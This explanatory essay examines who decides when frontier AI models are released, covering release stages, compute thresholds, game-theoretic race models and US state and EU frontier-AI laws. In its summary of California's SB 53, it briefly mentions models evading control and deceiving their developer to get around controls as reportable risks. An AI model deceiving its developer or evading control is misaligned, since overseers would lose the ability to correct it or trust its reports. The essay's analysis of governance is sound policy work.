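# Regulating AI developers or coordinating them: who decides when a frontier model is released

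## Release decisions and the two ways of controlling them

An AI developer, a company that trains AI models, must decide whether to make each model available outside the company, and if so when, to whom and with what safeguards. Developers have so far mostly made this release decision themselves. Whether they should continue to do so is now a policy dispute, mainly about frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time.

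Two documents from the first week of June 2026 show the main lines of disagreement. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, set out a plan for federal law in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. It held that democratic governments must determine the rules and that no single company should decide the pace of AI development. Days later, on 4 June, the research institute of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. They wrote that Anthropic would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. The Philadelphia Inquirer presented these as rival approaches in *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*.

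Regulation and coordination differ, though less than they seem to. OpenAI wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing office, to evaluate the most capable models before release, but without the power to approve or block them, so the developer would still decide. Favaro and Clark want policymakers and outside researchers involved in a pause, and don't think a few companies could improvise one among themselves. They also accept that somebody would have to adjudicate.

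### What a release is, and what a developer can take back

Models usually reach people in stages. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, distinguished six levels of access, from a system that nobody outside the company can use to one whose every component anyone can download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a similar scale. Four stages matter most for who controls a release.

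| Stage | Who can use the model | What the developer can take back |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's own staff and systems | Access, at any time |
| Selected partners | Testers, officials or chosen customers | Access, as long as the partners hold no copy |
| Public service | Anyone, through an app or a programming interface | Access, for one user or for everyone |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone with the hardware to run the model | Almost nothing |

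A company can start using a model internally well before the public hears of it. A chart in Anthropic's June essay gives separate dates for staff access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview and for its release. In the most secretive cases, as Solaiman pointed out, only a select group inside the company may know that a system exists.

Developers often give partners access to a model in order to test it. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in four sizes over nine months, from smallest to largest, while it and outside partners studied possible harms. Governments can be partners too. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let US officials evaluate new models before their public release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).

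With a public service, the model stays on servers the developer controls and users only send it requests. The developer can watch for misuse, limit how many requests a user makes, tighten the safeguards or cut somebody off. Researchers call this structured access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which proposes that regulators run tiered access of this kind, treats all the existing schemes as decisions a developer makes about its own interface.

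Developers can also release a model's weights for download, as Meta did with Llama 4 and DeepSeek did with R1. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model without the developer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the risks of such a release as international and irreversible, because copies spread and users can remove the safeguards fairly easily. Restricting who may download the weights helps only a little, and Solaiman judged it unreliable because a recipient can pass them on. Weights can also become public before the developer chooses to release them. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, planning to release the weights later, but somebody leaked them after 12 days.

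A legal power to reverse a release is very useful when the developer hosts the model, but it does very little once thousands of people have copied the weights. Any effective check on open weights therefore has to come before release. Even for a hosted model, withdrawal only ends access and doesn't undo attacks people have already carried out with the model.

### Training compute as a threshold

A law about frontier models needs a way to identify them, preferably before anyone has measured what they can do. The usual test is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. One common threshold is 10²⁵ operations, or ten trillion trillion.

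A rule of thumb helps to give the number some meaning. Training a standard language model takes roughly

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where the parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model (its weights) and the tokens are the word fragments in its training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of text comes to 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³, or about 10²⁵ operations. One advanced chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need nearly 800 years for the job. Ten thousand of them would need about a month.

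The European Union's AI Act, as enacted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and it places extra duties on the developers of such models. California's SB 53, a 2025 state law on frontier models, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶.

A compute threshold is appealing because a developer can estimate compute in advance and an auditor can check it against records of chips and running time. But compute is only a proxy for capability, and as training methods improve, the same capability takes less compute each year. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary safety policy, includes an illustrative calculation in which efficiency triples every year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁵ operations today would need about 3.3 × 10²⁴ next year, so it would fall below the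 threshold with the same capabilities.

Anthropic's policy uses capability thresholds instead. One is whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Capability thresholds are closer to what people are worried about, but somebody has to judge whether a model has crossed one, and that can be hard. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. A compute threshold can settle without much argument which models get reviewed, but somebody still has to decide the outcome of each review.

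### The default: developers decide for themselves

In 2023 Solaiman wrote that AI developers largely decide how to release their systems. This is still the default in the United States. The most detailed constraints are often those developers write for themselves.

Anthropic's policy shows how such a constraint works and how it can change. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version, from September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, reasoning that the world could end up less safe if one developer stopped while others carried on with weaker protections. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company says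 it cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. It keeps some commitments that depend on what competitors do. In April Anthropic clarified that it also remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but in most circumstances it hasn't promised to, so the decision is largely at its discretion.

There is a reasonable case for leaving the decision to the developer. The developer probably understands the model better than anyone else, and it can hold back without waiting for a statute or for its rivals. Developers sometimes do this even when it costs them money. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, the software that detects dangerous requests, weren't yet good enough. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model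 to address security* (2026) reported that the delay was six weeks and that Anthropic had also limited its own employees' use of a model.

But a developer may know its model well without knowing how it will affect everybody else. Solaiman doubted that a single organisation often has the range of expertise needed to judge those effects. The developer also has revenue at stake, and it can rewrite its own policy, as Anthropic did in February. Anthropic's restraint on one occasion is weak evidence of what its competitors would do, or of what Anthropic itself would do if the delay lasted a year.

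The US government has mostly worked with this arrangement instead of replacing it. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) summarizes its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." But several laws, including SB 53, now limit the companies' discretion by building on their policies, and in the summer of 2026 Washington intervened twice to restrict or delay access to particular models.

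### Regulating developers and coordinating them

Proposals to change the default take two basic forms. Under regulation, an outside authority imposes duties on each developer separately, such as publishing a safety policy, submitting a model for testing or waiting for permission. Developers can instead coordinate by tying their own choices to what the others do, either by agreement or through a shared body. The simplest example is a conditional pause, in which a developer commits to slow or stop if the other leading developers verifiably do the same.

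If one company refuses to go along, a duty to submit models for testing still binds every other company under the authority's jurisdiction, whereas a conditional pause may never begin because its condition has not been met.

By the summer of 2026 the heads of three leading developers had each published a plan, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compared each plan to an existing institution. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a release, modelled on the US aviation regulator. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body that industry would fund and the federal government would oversee, much like the one that regulates American stockbrokers. Sam Altman of OpenAI favoured a US-led international forum to certify countries and companies, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

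A single scheme can regulate developers and coordinate them at once, so these plans don't divide neatly into two groups. A law could order every developer above some threshold to stop training at the same time. The duty would come from outside, but each company would hold back alongside its rivals. In November, Amodei (2026) suggested something of this kind in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, when he floated legislation that would let a federal centre determine when a pause in training is warranted. In the same essay, he called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, and argued for going slowly enough to stay safe. A standards body like the one Hassabis proposed would also do some of each, since its members would fund and follow common rules, while a government would supervise and might eventually make the rules compulsory.

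### Four questions to ask of any proposal

Words like "oversight" and "pause" leave open who actually holds the authority. Four questions bring it out:

1. Who starts a review?
2. Who judges the evidence?
3. Who can stop the release?
4. Who can lift or overturn the stop?

Favaro and Clark gave a similar list when they wrote that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. The power to stop a release should be listed separately from the power to judge because different parties can hold them. Under OpenAI's blueprint, for example, government testers would assess the model but publish nothing binding, and only the developer could stop its release.

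Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic (2026) listed as current on 2 December 2026, is an example of the default case. Under this policy, Anthropic starts the review. It publishes a risk report every three to six months, and adds further analyses when it determines that a new model is significantly more capable or poses significantly greater risks than the models it has already analysed publicly.

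Anthropic also judges the evidence. Its own experts draft the report, and the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on whether the assessment is adequate. The policy guarantees outside review in only two situations. One is when the report covers a model that Anthropic believes could automate AI research and the public version omits important information. The other is when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's board, asks for a review. The reviewers may publish their disagreements, but the policy gives them no veto.

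The same two executives can stop a release. The board and the trust normally learn of the decision afterwards. Their approval is needed only when the case for release relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk that other developers' models already pose.

Amodei said in November that he could extend the delay if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January. If it is satisfied, the policy does not require it to get an outsider's agreement before it ends the delay and goes ahead with the release.

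## Why each developer's choice depends on its rivals

When Anthropic gave up its promise to pause even if other developers did not, it cited what they would do in the meantime. This reasoning predates the promise. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, asked why a company that would rather build AI carefully might cut corners anyway.

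Testing a system, studying its likely effects and being willing to delay it all take time and money, and delay hurts a developer more if the first company to finish gets the largest reward. If one developer reduces its safety work to move faster, its expected place in the race improves and everyone else's gets worse, so the others have a reason to reduce theirs too. Once they have all done so, their relative positions are roughly what they were before, but their systems are riskier. Every developer would have preferred that they all stay careful. Economists call this a collective action problem.

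A problem of this kind can benefit everyone outside the industry. In a price war, for example, the companies all lose but their customers pay less. Askell and colleagues think a race to the bottom on safety is different because much of the harm from AI would fall on people other than the developer and its customers.

They also considered why drug companies, which gain a lot from reaching the market early, don't race to the bottom on safety. They thought the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure already make safety failures expensive for them. Those pressures appeared weaker in AI.

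### A two-developer example

Suppose developers A and B have each trained a model that could do serious damage. Each must either hold its model back for more safety work or release it now. The numbers below measure how good each outcome is for the developer, counting everything it cares about, not only profit.

| | B holds | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A releases | A gets 4, B gets 0 | 1 each |

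Whatever B does, A does better by releasing. A gets 4 instead of 3 if B holds, and 1 instead of 0 if B releases. The same is true for B, so in this prisoner's dilemma both release and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding.

Trust doesn't help in this version. If A thinks B will hold with probability *p*, holding is worth 3*p* to A on average, and releasing is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), which is 3*p* + 1. Releasing is worth 1 more whatever *p* is, so even a developer that is certain its rival will hold has a reason to release.

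### What penalties, repetition and trust change

A regulator could change these payoffs by fining any developer that releases early. The expected fine, *f*, is the chance of having to pay multiplied by the amount. Releasing then yields 4 − *f* if the rival holds and 1 − *f* if the rival releases, while holding yields 3 and 0, as before. Once *f* is above 1, holding is the better choice whatever the rival does. If the regulator catches only one early release in four, the fine has to be above 4. This works even if the developers don't trust each other, but someone must have the power to fine both of them.

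Without a regulator, the developers might still hold back if they expect to face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose they agree to hold in every round, but once either one sees the other cheat, both release in every round after that. Let the discount factor *d*, between 0 and 1, be the value a developer puts on a payoff in the next round compared with the same payoff now.

Holding forever is worth 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + … = 3/(1 − *d*)

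Cheating now is worth 4 + *d* + *d*² + … = 4 + *d*/(1 − *d*)

Multiplying both totals by (1 − *d*) shows that holding is at least as good when 3 ≥ 4(1 − *d*) + *d*, which simplifies to *d* ≥ 1/3, so a developer that cares moderately about the next round will keep the agreement.

That assumes the rival notices immediately. If cheating goes unseen for *k* rounds, the cheater collects 4 in each of them before its payoff drops to 1, and the condition becomes *d*^*k* ≥ 1/3. The agreement holds with a delay of about ten rounds at *d* = 0.9, since 0.9¹⁰ is 0.35 and 0.9¹¹ is 0.31, but with a delay of only one round at *d* = 0.5.

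Ending the agreement forever is also a harsh response to what might have been a misunderstanding. Askell and colleagues note that some forgiveness can keep an error from setting off a cycle of distrust. But a milder punishment is also a weaker deterrent. If the punishment for cheating is a single round in which both release before going back to holding, *d* must be at least 1/2 for the agreement to last.

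The more serious worry is that the companies may not play many rounds. Askell and colleagues point out that if AI progress is very rapid, the situation may be closer to a game played once, which in this example means a low *d*. The formula also doesn't account for the possibility that a cheater might use the hidden rounds to get so far ahead that its rival can no longer punish it.

Suppose instead that the developers value mutual restraint more highly, so that each gets 5 if both hold, while the other payoffs stay the same. A developer that releases while its rival holds still gets 4, which is now less than it would get by holding. Holding is worth 5*p* to A and releasing is worth 3*p* + 1, so holding is at least as good once *p* reaches 1/2. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt. It has two stable outcomes, one where both hold and one where both release. A developer that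 wants to hold may release only because it doubts that its rival will hold, and reassurance alone can be enough to change its mind.

Policies for controlling releases mostly work on one of these quantities. Fines, liability and a power to block make releasing less attractive. Monitoring shortens the time that cheating goes unseen. Publishing safety plans or opening a company to outside testers gives rivals grounds for trust. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) recommends joint safety testing and sharing of incidents, which might do the same. Trust matters a great deal if mutual restraint is worth 5, but if it is worth 3 and the developers choose only once, trust makes no difference without a penalty.

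### How much safety a race can remove

There are more than two real developers, and they choose how careful to be, not just whether to be careful. An older model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), includes both features. In it, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and each team picks a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's system then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

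The model also includes a variable that Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, *e*. A team doesn't mind who succeeds when *e* = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the result is simple. In equilibrium, where no team gains by changing its choice alone, every team picks

*s* = *µ*/(*en*) if *µ* is less than *en*, and *s* = 1 otherwise

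so the probability of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*) in the first case and zero in the second. Take *µ* = 1. Two teams with maximum enmity have a 50% chance of disaster and five such teams have an 80% chance. Halving the enmity brings the five teams down to 60% and the two teams down to zero.

These percentages aren't forecasts, because the model has one finish line and one winner, whereas today's developers keep releasing new models and overtaking one another. The direction of the effects still applies. When teams don't know their capabilities, the race becomes more dangerous with more competitors or more hostility between them. A developer can have high enmity (*e*) without being petty. If it is convinced that its rivals would handle powerful AI badly, in this model it will take more risks to beat them.

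Surprisingly, knowing more about a rival can make disaster more likely. In Armstrong and colleagues' example with two hostile teams, the chance of disaster rises from 1/2 to 2/3 if both know each other's capabilities, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. Askell and colleagues want companies to be more open to build trust. I don't think this conflicts with Armstrong and colleagues' result, at least in principle, because the openness they want is about what a rival intends and does rather than how strong it is.

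 A monitoring scheme could show that a developer is holding back without showing how close it is to its next breakthrough.

### What developers did between 2023 and 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published an open letter asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Signatories included Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Developers did not heed the letter, as the institute acknowledges in its *Statement* (2026). The prisoner's dilemma predicts this outcome, because the letter set no penalty for continuing and gave no developer much reason to expect that the others would stop. But a developer that thought its next model was harmless would have ignored the letter even without rivals, so the episode is only weak evidence for the race argument.

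Anthropic's policy change in February 2026 is more informative because the company dropped a promise and explained why. It had made the promise hoping that its policy would lead other developers to adopt similar ones, and that evidence of dangerous capabilities would then persuade companies and governments to act together.

Some of this worked. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and some companies built filters to block requests for help with biological weapons. Anthropic introduced its own stronger safeguards in May 2025 and considered the burden reasonable.

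The trouble was with what came next. Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite:

- Its capability thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies finished after more powerful models had already arrived.
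- The political climate had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and federal action on safety had been slow.
- One company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards by itself. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

Each reason has a counterpart in the example. Ambiguous evidence makes it harder to convince a rival to hold, an inactive government imposes no fine, and expensive safeguards increase the advantage of releasing over holding. Developers copied one another's cheap precautions and Anthropic backed away from the expensive one, which is roughly what the race argument predicts.

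Still, this is a company's own account of a decision that suited it commercially. According to Semafor, an executive argued against pausing alone, saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A developer would say this whether it sincerely feared a less safe world or wanted to drop a costly promise.

Critics worried about how Anthropic's policy change would affect everyone else. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some no longer valued such commitments from any developer. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, described a vicious cycle in its newsletter *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security*, in which looser commitments speed up development and faster development encourages further loosening. Heidy Khlaaf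 of the AI Now Institute instead thought Anthropic's policy had always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on harm from the AI people already use.

Criticism of Anthropic peaked on 18 November, the day before its shares began trading, with *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by the Center for AI Safety. The statement accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI while warning about it, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The signatories included the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed AI up. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the center's announcement cited Anthropic's dropped commitment to pause unilaterally. "Quietly" is arguable, since Anthropic had explained the changes in a long public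 post, but the main charge doesn't depend on that word. The charge is also compatible with the race argument, because a promise can have value even if competition explains why a company weakened it.

Two other decisions in 2026 fit the prisoner's dilemma less well. In April, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners instead of releasing it to the public. Amodei later wrote that the model had revealed very real risks to cybersecurity that could disrupt finance and critical infrastructure. Anthropic restricted access without an agreement that its rivals would do the same with comparable models.

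But the company gave up less than a developer that chooses "hold" in the example, because partners could still use the model. Askell and colleagues admit that dividing behaviour into cooperating and defecting is too simple, and this case is a good example. Anthropic also did not stay this cautious for long across its range of models. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public, which the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* called significantly more capable than previous releases.

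The second decision came in the autumn. Besides delaying general releases, Anthropic postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said Anthropic would use the time mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, or how reliably it acts as its developers intend. In a passage excerpted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he called this a very substantial delay because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

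So a developer did hold back a release alone, at some disadvantage to itself. This may be because holding back hurt it less than the example assumes. Anthropic's shares jumped on the news, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, and the announcement came as safety advocates were increasingly criticizing the company. Investors and critics may both have made restraint more attractive. A single rise in the share price is weak evidence for that, however, and a six-week delay may simply be short enough for a developer to withstand. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China.

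Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September after three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Fortune (2026), he said that both companies cared more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety.

### Is it really a prisoner's dilemma?

One objection to the race argument is that being first may be less valuable than it implies. A company that arrives later can learn from the leader's research, see what customers want and wait for the rules to settle. Askell and colleagues accept that these advantages often outweigh those of going first. If they do in AI, developers have less reason to hurry and less pressure to cut back on safety. They say their paper analyzes more pessimistic scenarios, in which going first is at least moderately valuable.

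Another objection is that, although being first is valuable, developers would still rather cooperate than win a reckless race. If so, they are in an assurance game, and calling it a prisoner's dilemma makes cooperation look harder than it is. A repeated prisoner's dilemma can also resemble an assurance game, because a developer that expects to deal with the same rivals for years has to weigh the gains from cheating now against the loss of their cooperation later.

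Developers' public statements can't show which game they are in. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower improvement in AI capabilities and warned of a race to the bottom. A developer in an assurance game would say that sincerely, but one in a prisoner's dilemma would also like its rivals to slow down, since it gets 4 instead of 1 if they hold while it releases. Actions that require a sacrifice, such as the autumn delay, are better evidence, though there are few so far.

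How to judge Anthropic's old promise depends on which game the developers are in. In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer that promises to hold no matter what gets 0 and its rival gets 4, so Anthropic was right to want something in return. In the assurance game, a rival that believes the promise does better by holding too, because it gets 5 by holding and 4 by releasing. The critics' case for an unconditional promise is therefore strongest if the other developers want to hold and would release mainly because they doubt that their rivals will hold.

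Askell and colleagues note that any change that solves the prisoner's dilemma also solves the stag hunt, but not the reverse. A solution to the prisoner's dilemma therefore works even if nobody knows which of the two games developers are playing. In the example, an expected fine above 1 makes holding the best choice whether mutual restraint is worth 3 or 5, whereas complete trust that the rival will hold does so only at 5. A smaller fine has no effect in the one-round prisoner's dilemma but can still help in the stag hunt. With an expected fine of 0.5, holding is the better choice if a developer thinks its rival is more than 25% likely to hold, compared with 50% without the fine.

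This favours preparing for the harder game, but doing so has drawbacks. Penalties require an authority with power over every serious competitor, and Askell and colleagues warn that treating companies as driven only by profit can be self-fulfilling.

Neither game covers a developer that doesn't think its models are dangerous. Suppose its payoff is 0.5 when both developers hold and 1 when both release. It then has no reason to want an agreement, and proof that its rival will hold makes releasing more attractive. A fine could still stop it, but the expected fine would have to exceed 3.5 to make holding its best choice whatever its rival does.

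## Testing, disclosure and liability rules that leave the release to the developer

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier models, but none of these laws lets the state stop a release because a model is dangerous. They require the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, follow what they published and report serious incidents. Only California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, is in force so far. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027, though some of SB 315's main duties begin a year later.

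### A release under California's law

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue plans to release a model that took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train. The text of SB 53 in the AGORA archive (2025) would take it through these steps:

1. The company works out whether the law covers it. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. A developer above it has extra duties if its revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. This company is over both lines.
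2. It publishes a safety framework and follows it. The framework has to address ten topics, including how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies and how it reviews both when deciding whether to deploy a model.
3. It assesses the model under the framework and makes the release decision.
4. No later than the release, it publishes a transparency report. This gives the model's intended uses and restrictions, and summarises the risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.
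5. After the release, it reports any critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

Here, "catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The definition excludes harm done to many people one at a time.

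The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. A developer has to report the theft of a model's weights, or a loss of control, only if it results in death or injury. The only kind of incident that doesn't require harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, and this counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. The state will therefore hear about most reportable incidents only after somebody has been hurt.

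Frontier developers below the $500 million annual revenue threshold must publish a shorter transparency report and report incidents, but the penalty clause covers only developers above it. The attorney general can sue those larger developers for up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just over the threshold and a much smaller share for the leading developers.

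### What New York and Illinois changed

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025. That version of RAISE would have barred the release of models that pose certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank. IAPP's *The new frontier* reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature amend it. The amending bill, S 8828, replaced the earlier text with one that closely resembles California's law (New York State Senate, 2026). Hochul had signed the amending bill by late March 2026, according to MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026).

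Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. The thresholds and the definition of catastrophic risk are practically the same in all three states.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
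| Ordinary incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

It is unclear when the Illinois requirement for transparency reports begins. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), lists the reports among the duties that begin in 2028. But the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies that date only to the framework and the audit. Its wording suggests that the reports start in 2027, a year before the framework whose results they are supposed to summarise.

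New York and Illinois also forbid a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers the company's identity, owners and contacts, so although the requirement resembles a licence, it does not depend on the model's safety. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

The audit is the most important difference. No other US jurisdiction requires one, according to Dunne's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). Legislators in the other two states considered something similar. An early version of RAISE required outside evaluation, and SB 53 gained such a requirement in July 2025, but both bills lost it before becoming law, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

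In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor checks whether the developer substantially complied with the law, including its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass.

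### How far a framework binds the company that wrote it

All three laws make it a violation for a large developer to break its own framework. If the framework rules out releasing a model that crosses some threshold without certain safeguards, and the developer does so anyway, the attorney general can sue. But if the framework leaves the matter to the chief executive's judgement, there may be nothing to enforce. The strength of the rule therefore depends largely on how specific the framework is, and a developer that makes precise promises risks more fines than one that makes vague ones.

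Anthropic supported SB 53, arguing that it would stop companies from quietly abandoning their safety practices as competition intensifies. The law does make this harder to do quietly, but a developer can still weaken its safety framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. That wording apparently allows a developer to release a model under the weaker framework and publish the justification a few weeks later.

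Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53, and California can fine the company for breaking it. Anthropic also has a Responsible Scaling Policy, which remains voluntary and can differ from the compliance framework. California could act on that policy only in special circumstances, for example if Anthropic made misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk.

That ban on misleading statements may turn out to be one of the more useful parts of these laws. It applies even when a company's framework is vague, although it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. The laws are also useful to a developer that wants to be careful, because its competitors must now disclose their risk assessments too. This could help if the developers are in an assurance game.

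There is little public evidence yet on how well the laws work. California must publish yearly summaries of incidents from January 2027, but these will be anonymised and aggregated.

### The European version

CSIS found that the EU's AI Act covers more models, more kinds of risk and a wider set of harms than the state laws do. Its compute threshold is a tenth of theirs, and the European Commission can also designate models below it. The risks it covers include large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights.

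Under the Act as enacted, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach the threshold. It must also evaluate the model, reduce any systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. Most developers show that they comply by signing the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but a company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's duties in some other way.

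The Code's safety and security chapter goes further than SB 53 on the release itself. A signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, assesses the model against them and commits not to go ahead unless it finds the risk acceptable. It also sends the Commission's AI Office a report on the model, normally by the time of release. It usually has to bring in independent evaluators, but not, for instance, when the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. The developer still decides whether the risk is acceptable, and it doesn't have to wait for the AI Office to agree.

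The Commission's stronger powers come later. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through appointed experts, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in turnover, that is $1.5 billion, or 500 times the largest single penalty in New York or Illinois.

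Under the Act's original timetable, the duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's power to recall a model gives a developer a strong reason to take its questions seriously while the developer hosts the model on its own servers. The fine is the main threat once the weights can be downloaded, because nobody can recall the copies.

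### Regulating models, uses or companies

Each of these laws has to define what it covers, and that definition affects which releases get any scrutiny. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, compared laws that apply to models with certain properties, to particular uses of AI, or to companies.

Their main complaint about models is that training compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, though it almost certainly took far less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Letting such a model reason for longer improves its answers further without using more training compute.

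Compute is also hard to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the computing used to generate artificial training data, or the computing used in a failed run that the developer restarts from an earlier point. SB 53 settles part of this by counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. It doesn't count the computing a model uses to answer questions.

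A law could regulate models based directly on their dangerous capabilities, but then a developer could avoid regulation by not looking for them. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this a perverse incentive, especially while the public depends on developers to find out what their models can do.

Regulating how AI is used has different problems. A bank that uses AI to decide on loans can assess whether the decisions are fair, but it can't easily tell whether the model learned during training to deceive people. Rules on use can also apply very broadly. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought a Texas bill, HB 1709, might have required a small business to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media, because the site's algorithm influences who sees the ad.

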